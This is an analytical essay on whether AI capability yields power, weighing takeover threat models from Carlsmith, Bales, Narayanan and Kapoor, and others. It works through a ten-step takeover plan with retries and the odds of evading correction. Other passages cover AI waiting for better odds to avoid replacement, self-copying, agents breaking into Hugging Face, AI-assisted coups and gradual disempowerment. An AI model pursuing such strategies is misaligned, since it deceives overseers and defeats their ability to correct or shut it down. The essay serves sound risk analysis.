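The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) admits that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he argues, it isn't enough to gain power, because physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He accepts that a digital mind could have a successful politician's skills and drives. But companies mostly train AI systems on tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at these has much to do with gaining power.

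The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate capability from power. In a 2025 essay they argued that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", matters rather than intelligence. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A better model at the port would still need a board willing to keep it, a supplier with diesel to sell and a bank willing to release the money. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that the distinction between capability and power is central to the disagreement, because people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system is more powerful.

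The Internet Governance Project explains the gap by describing several kinds of control. Individuals control their own behaviour, for example by eating when hungry. People also control one another through prices, laws and languages, which nobody directs. Governments try to steer all this through public policy, but they have imperfect knowledge and interests of their own, and they need other people's agreement. The project thinks digital technology affects this kind of steering only weakly. An AI system that took over a finance ministry would therefore gain only the ministry's own weak controls. But a government can stay in power without precise control, even if it misses its inflation target for ten years.

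### Friction

In The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the obstacles a plan meets in the real world. He complains that in stories about AI takeover, only the humans meet friction. His main example of friction is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and needed to know which Ukrainians would fight and which would collaborate. Informants, spies and senior officers each told the person above them what that person wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to manipulate the companies' software into raising prices, and American health officials who could not persuade enough people to wear masks during the pandemic.

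These examples show that neither intelligence nor public office enables anyone to predict people reliably. They are weaker evidence about takeover. Putin's failure to take Kyiv did not cost him control of Russia. Health officials needed most of the public to change its habits every day, but coup plotters may need only a few hundred officers to believe that the coup has already succeeded. Elkus accepts that his objections do not decisively refute takeover scenarios.

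### Would much greater intelligence change this?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes people who think understanding society would change nearly everything, including one claim that a machine which thinks faster and better than a person could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The persuasion experiments with debaters and canvassers give this claim little support, since the AI changed opinions only modestly and most of the effect wore off.

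*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a more careful reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The paper concedes that small differences in intelligence are hard to judge, but argues that the same is true of size, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. In its example, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it does not show that intelligence brings power.

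The usual argument that greater intelligence would lead to control compares people with chimpanzees, whose fate is in our hands, supposedly because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power grew out of culture and technology that people built up over generations. AI systems would not have to repeat that history, though, because they start with access to much of what it produced.

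The AI Futures Project also argues that AI will gain influence because people use it, often without asking their institutions. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that people consult AI, but not whether they follow its advice. The project thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It adds that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that intelligence gives a system influence over institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

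They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Testing this prediction could show who is right. The donation experiment is some evidence against it, because Claude did better than professional canvassers, but giving away part of a small bonus goes only slightly against a person's interests.

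The two sides also disagree about how AI could learn about society. Narayanan and Kapoor think new social knowledge often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. A company could learn a great deal about persuasion from those conversations, but it probably couldn't learn which military officers would desert their commanders.

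Carlsmith's own view lies between these positions. A system's success depends on its abilities and on the strength of its opponents, who would have AI too. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a well-equipped organisation. It might also need money, workers and computing power, and the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. However, AI systems could take control collectively without any single system winning, just as humans have power over chimpanzees although no one person or institution rules the world.

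### A plan with ten steps

Much of this dispute is about how likely a plan with many steps is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan for taking control has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an 80 per cent chance regardless of how the others go. The chance of completing the plan is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Now suppose the system can try each step twice. It fails a step only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each step then has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding, and the ten-step plan has a chance of 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent.

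The second attempt helps only if people do not stop the system after the first one fails. If they stop it with probability d, the chance of completing each step is 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − d) × 0.8.

| Chance that a failed first attempt ends the plan | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 66% |
| 10% | 94.4% | 56% |
| 50% | 88% | 28% |
| 100% | 80% | 11% |

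Greater skill can help as much as a second attempt. A system with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step would complete a ten-step plan about 60 per cent of the time without retrying. Elkus, Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that intelligence could raise the chances that far, because the obstacle at most steps is other people. Even if they are right, a system with ordinary political skill could be dangerous if it suffered no consequences when it failed.

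The steps in a real plan are not independent. If the port's board caught the purchasing agent inventing a rival's price, it would check every later figure, so one failure would make the remaining steps harder. Success can make later steps easier, as it would if an agent gained control of the board's papers.

### Would people notice, and would they act?

Carlsmith defines "correction" as noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any. Correction is easy when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expects people to catch weaker systems first, and calls such cases warning shots. His examples include escaping from a contained environment and gaining unauthorised access to resources, so the break-in at Hugging Face fits his description well.

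Warning shots can lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith points out that accidents at nuclear plants led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he also gives reasons why warnings might not be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people would catch, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Companies might also carry on because their competitors do. Climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s.

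A system that can judge its own chances can also wait. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well for years and seek power only once circumstances had improved its odds. In the ten-step plan, it would skip attempts with an 80 per cent chance of success and wait for ones with 95 per cent. Waiting is risky because the developer may replace the system in the meantime, as the port's board plans to do at the end of the quarter.

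An AI system trying to take control has to understand people well enough to know who is watching and what would alarm them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged this when they spent days planning around a check that nobody was using.

### People who seize power with AI's help

The ten-step plan assumes that an AI system has to take control from people who resist it. Control could also change hands in ways that require the system to understand less about society, either because people supply that understanding or because nobody needs it.

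Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined one such route, in which people use AI to help them seize power. Plotters have always needed others to carry out their orders, and any of those people can refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems did much of this work, the plotters would depend on fewer people. The plotters could also supply what the AI systems lack, such as knowledge of which generals resent which ministers, and perhaps official authority that people already obey.

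Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI systems replaced 45 of them, that chance would rise to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

But plotters with fewer helpers could still face as many opponents. Officers outside the plot would still have their tanks, and a coup succeeds only if enough of those officers expect it to succeed. The government could use AI to look for plots, and the plotters' own AI systems might refuse to help.

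If such a coup succeeded, most of the population would lose power, even though AI had not taken control by itself. Bales counts this as a form of human disempowerment but treats it separately from AI takeover. The coup could still lead to an AI takeover if the new rulers came to rely on their AI systems so heavily that they could not take back the power they had given those systems.

### Institutions that stop needing people

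In 2025, Kulveit and co-authors described a slower route, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop depending on people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has practical reasons to keep its citizens reasonably healthy and content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. If AI systems did most of the work, those reasons would weaken, and a strike might no longer stop anything.

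Patel expects automated firms to beat their competitors in normal capitalist ways, without any one AI outthinking everyone else. He compares this to the case of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick's intelligence did not make him powerful, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that systems that do not prioritise gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. Something similar could happen among systems that have no interest in power and no understanding of how organisations are governed. Suppose 100 ports each use a purchasing agent, and 10 per cent of all new agents are hard to replace because of how they happen to keep their records. Each year, the ports replace 30 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 5 per cent of the hard-to-replace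 ones. If they start with 10 hard-to-replace agents, they will have about 26 after ten years, and the number will eventually level off at 40. It then stays there because the ports replace 2 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 each year, and 2 of the 20 new agents are hard to replace.

People might keep the legal right to intervene but lose the practical ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human control requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the system. The port's board, for example, could have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards.

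*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and suggests that control may be less about commanding other things than about setting and achieving goals. It concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. That is plausible, but this broad definition also covers many small, reversible losses, and a loss of control is a takeover only if people cannot undo it.

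Narayanan and Kapoor expect something much less worrying. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that more and more jobs will consist of working with and controlling AI. Because they expect AI to spread slowly, they also see many opportunities to intervene. Practical measures include limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends. None of these requires a person to approve every action. The port could also run without its agent for one week each year to check that it still can. But it would have to pay for this practice every year, while a rival port might not bother.

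In gradual disempowerment, people could lose control without any AI system taking it by itself. Managers, voters and customers would keep giving AI systems a little more to do, until those systems made the important decisions and nobody could take those decisions back.

### Catastrophe without agency

The three properties that Carlsmith looks for in one system could also be divided between a person and a machine. Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, could not plan a campaign and had no model of governments. The people who built and directed it supplied the strategy. A far more capable system with no model of society might help someone design a pathogen or shut down a country's electricity.

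The damage might be unintentional. Mumford warns that agents with real powers and narrow goals could do harm because they have no social understanding. The Internet Governance Project observes that viruses, cockroaches and rats compete very well with people without being superintelligent, and concludes that policymakers who fear a competing life form should watch biotechnology laboratories rather than AI developers. But these examples also show that something can hurt people while understanding very little about them.

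We could object that this is just the familiar danger of people using powerful technology carelessly or maliciously. When someone directs the machine, the person and the machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so understanding was still necessary and a human supplied it. One person can also closely direct only a limited number of systems. And a catastrophe might not leave anyone in power. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, with an opponent that works against the people trying to contain it.

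For these reasons, a catastrophe without agency would usually not count as a takeover. Someone who says that AI cannot take control by itself could be right about all such catastrophes, but they would be no less likely to happen.

### When does AI's gain become humanity's loss?

An AI system could gain a great deal of power and might still not take any from people. Bales thinks the argument that people would lose power often confuses "power to" with "power over", a distinction Lazar draws. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power. But a researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do many things with the money she earns, and her patients gain too. Instrumental convergence concerns what helps an agent achieve its goals, which is "power to", so it does not directly follow that people lose power when AI systems gain it.

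Bales describes three ways in which people could lose control to AI systems. AI systems dominate people if they have illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them. AI systems incapacitate people if they take away their ability to build good lives, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or friendships. And they disenfranchise humanity if they, rather than people, determine how civilisation develops. One of these can happen without another. If people kept the Earth while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be largely disenfranchised, though everyone might live well.

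AI systems might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives apply only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems below it are too weak to control people, while those far above it have little use for human workers and little to fear from human opponents. The zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already be too advanced to need or fear them. If it does exist and AI improves steadily, AI will probably pass through it at some point.

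Force might also be a bad strategy. Countries often get more from trade than from war, which is risky and expensive even for the winner. People would resist an AI system that attacked them, and they could use other AI systems against it or ally with some systems against others. Bales adds that trade can also create power, so a peaceful system might still gain influence over people through economic pressure or manipulation.

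An AI system could also harm people without trying to control them, by using up resources they need. It may gain from taking those resources even if people are neither useful nor dangerous to it, so the Goldilocks zone does not matter here. The risk depends on the scope of the system's goals. A trading system whose only goal is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could always use more. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals could together have a similar effect, as locusts do when they strip a field.

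He ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment:

1. Some AI systems will be driven by goals.
2. Some of these goals will be broad in scope.
3. People will not control the goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing.
4. The goals will give the systems reasons to seek power.
5. Some of the systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks.
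6. Goal-driven systems will outnumber people.
7. People will voluntarily give them substantial power.
8. The Goldilocks zone exists.
9. Force will work better for AI systems than peaceful cooperation.
10. AI systems will gain power in situations where this takes power away from others.

Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these were false, and Bales does not think it would be certain if all were true. He finds the case fairly strong given the assumptions of the people who worry most, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

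The ten claims don't include a requirement that an AI system understand society. Understanding society could help make a system more capable than people at relevant tasks. But if the seventh claim is true, a system may need less of this understanding, because it needs to know much less about people to keep power they have given it than to win power from people who are trying to stop it.
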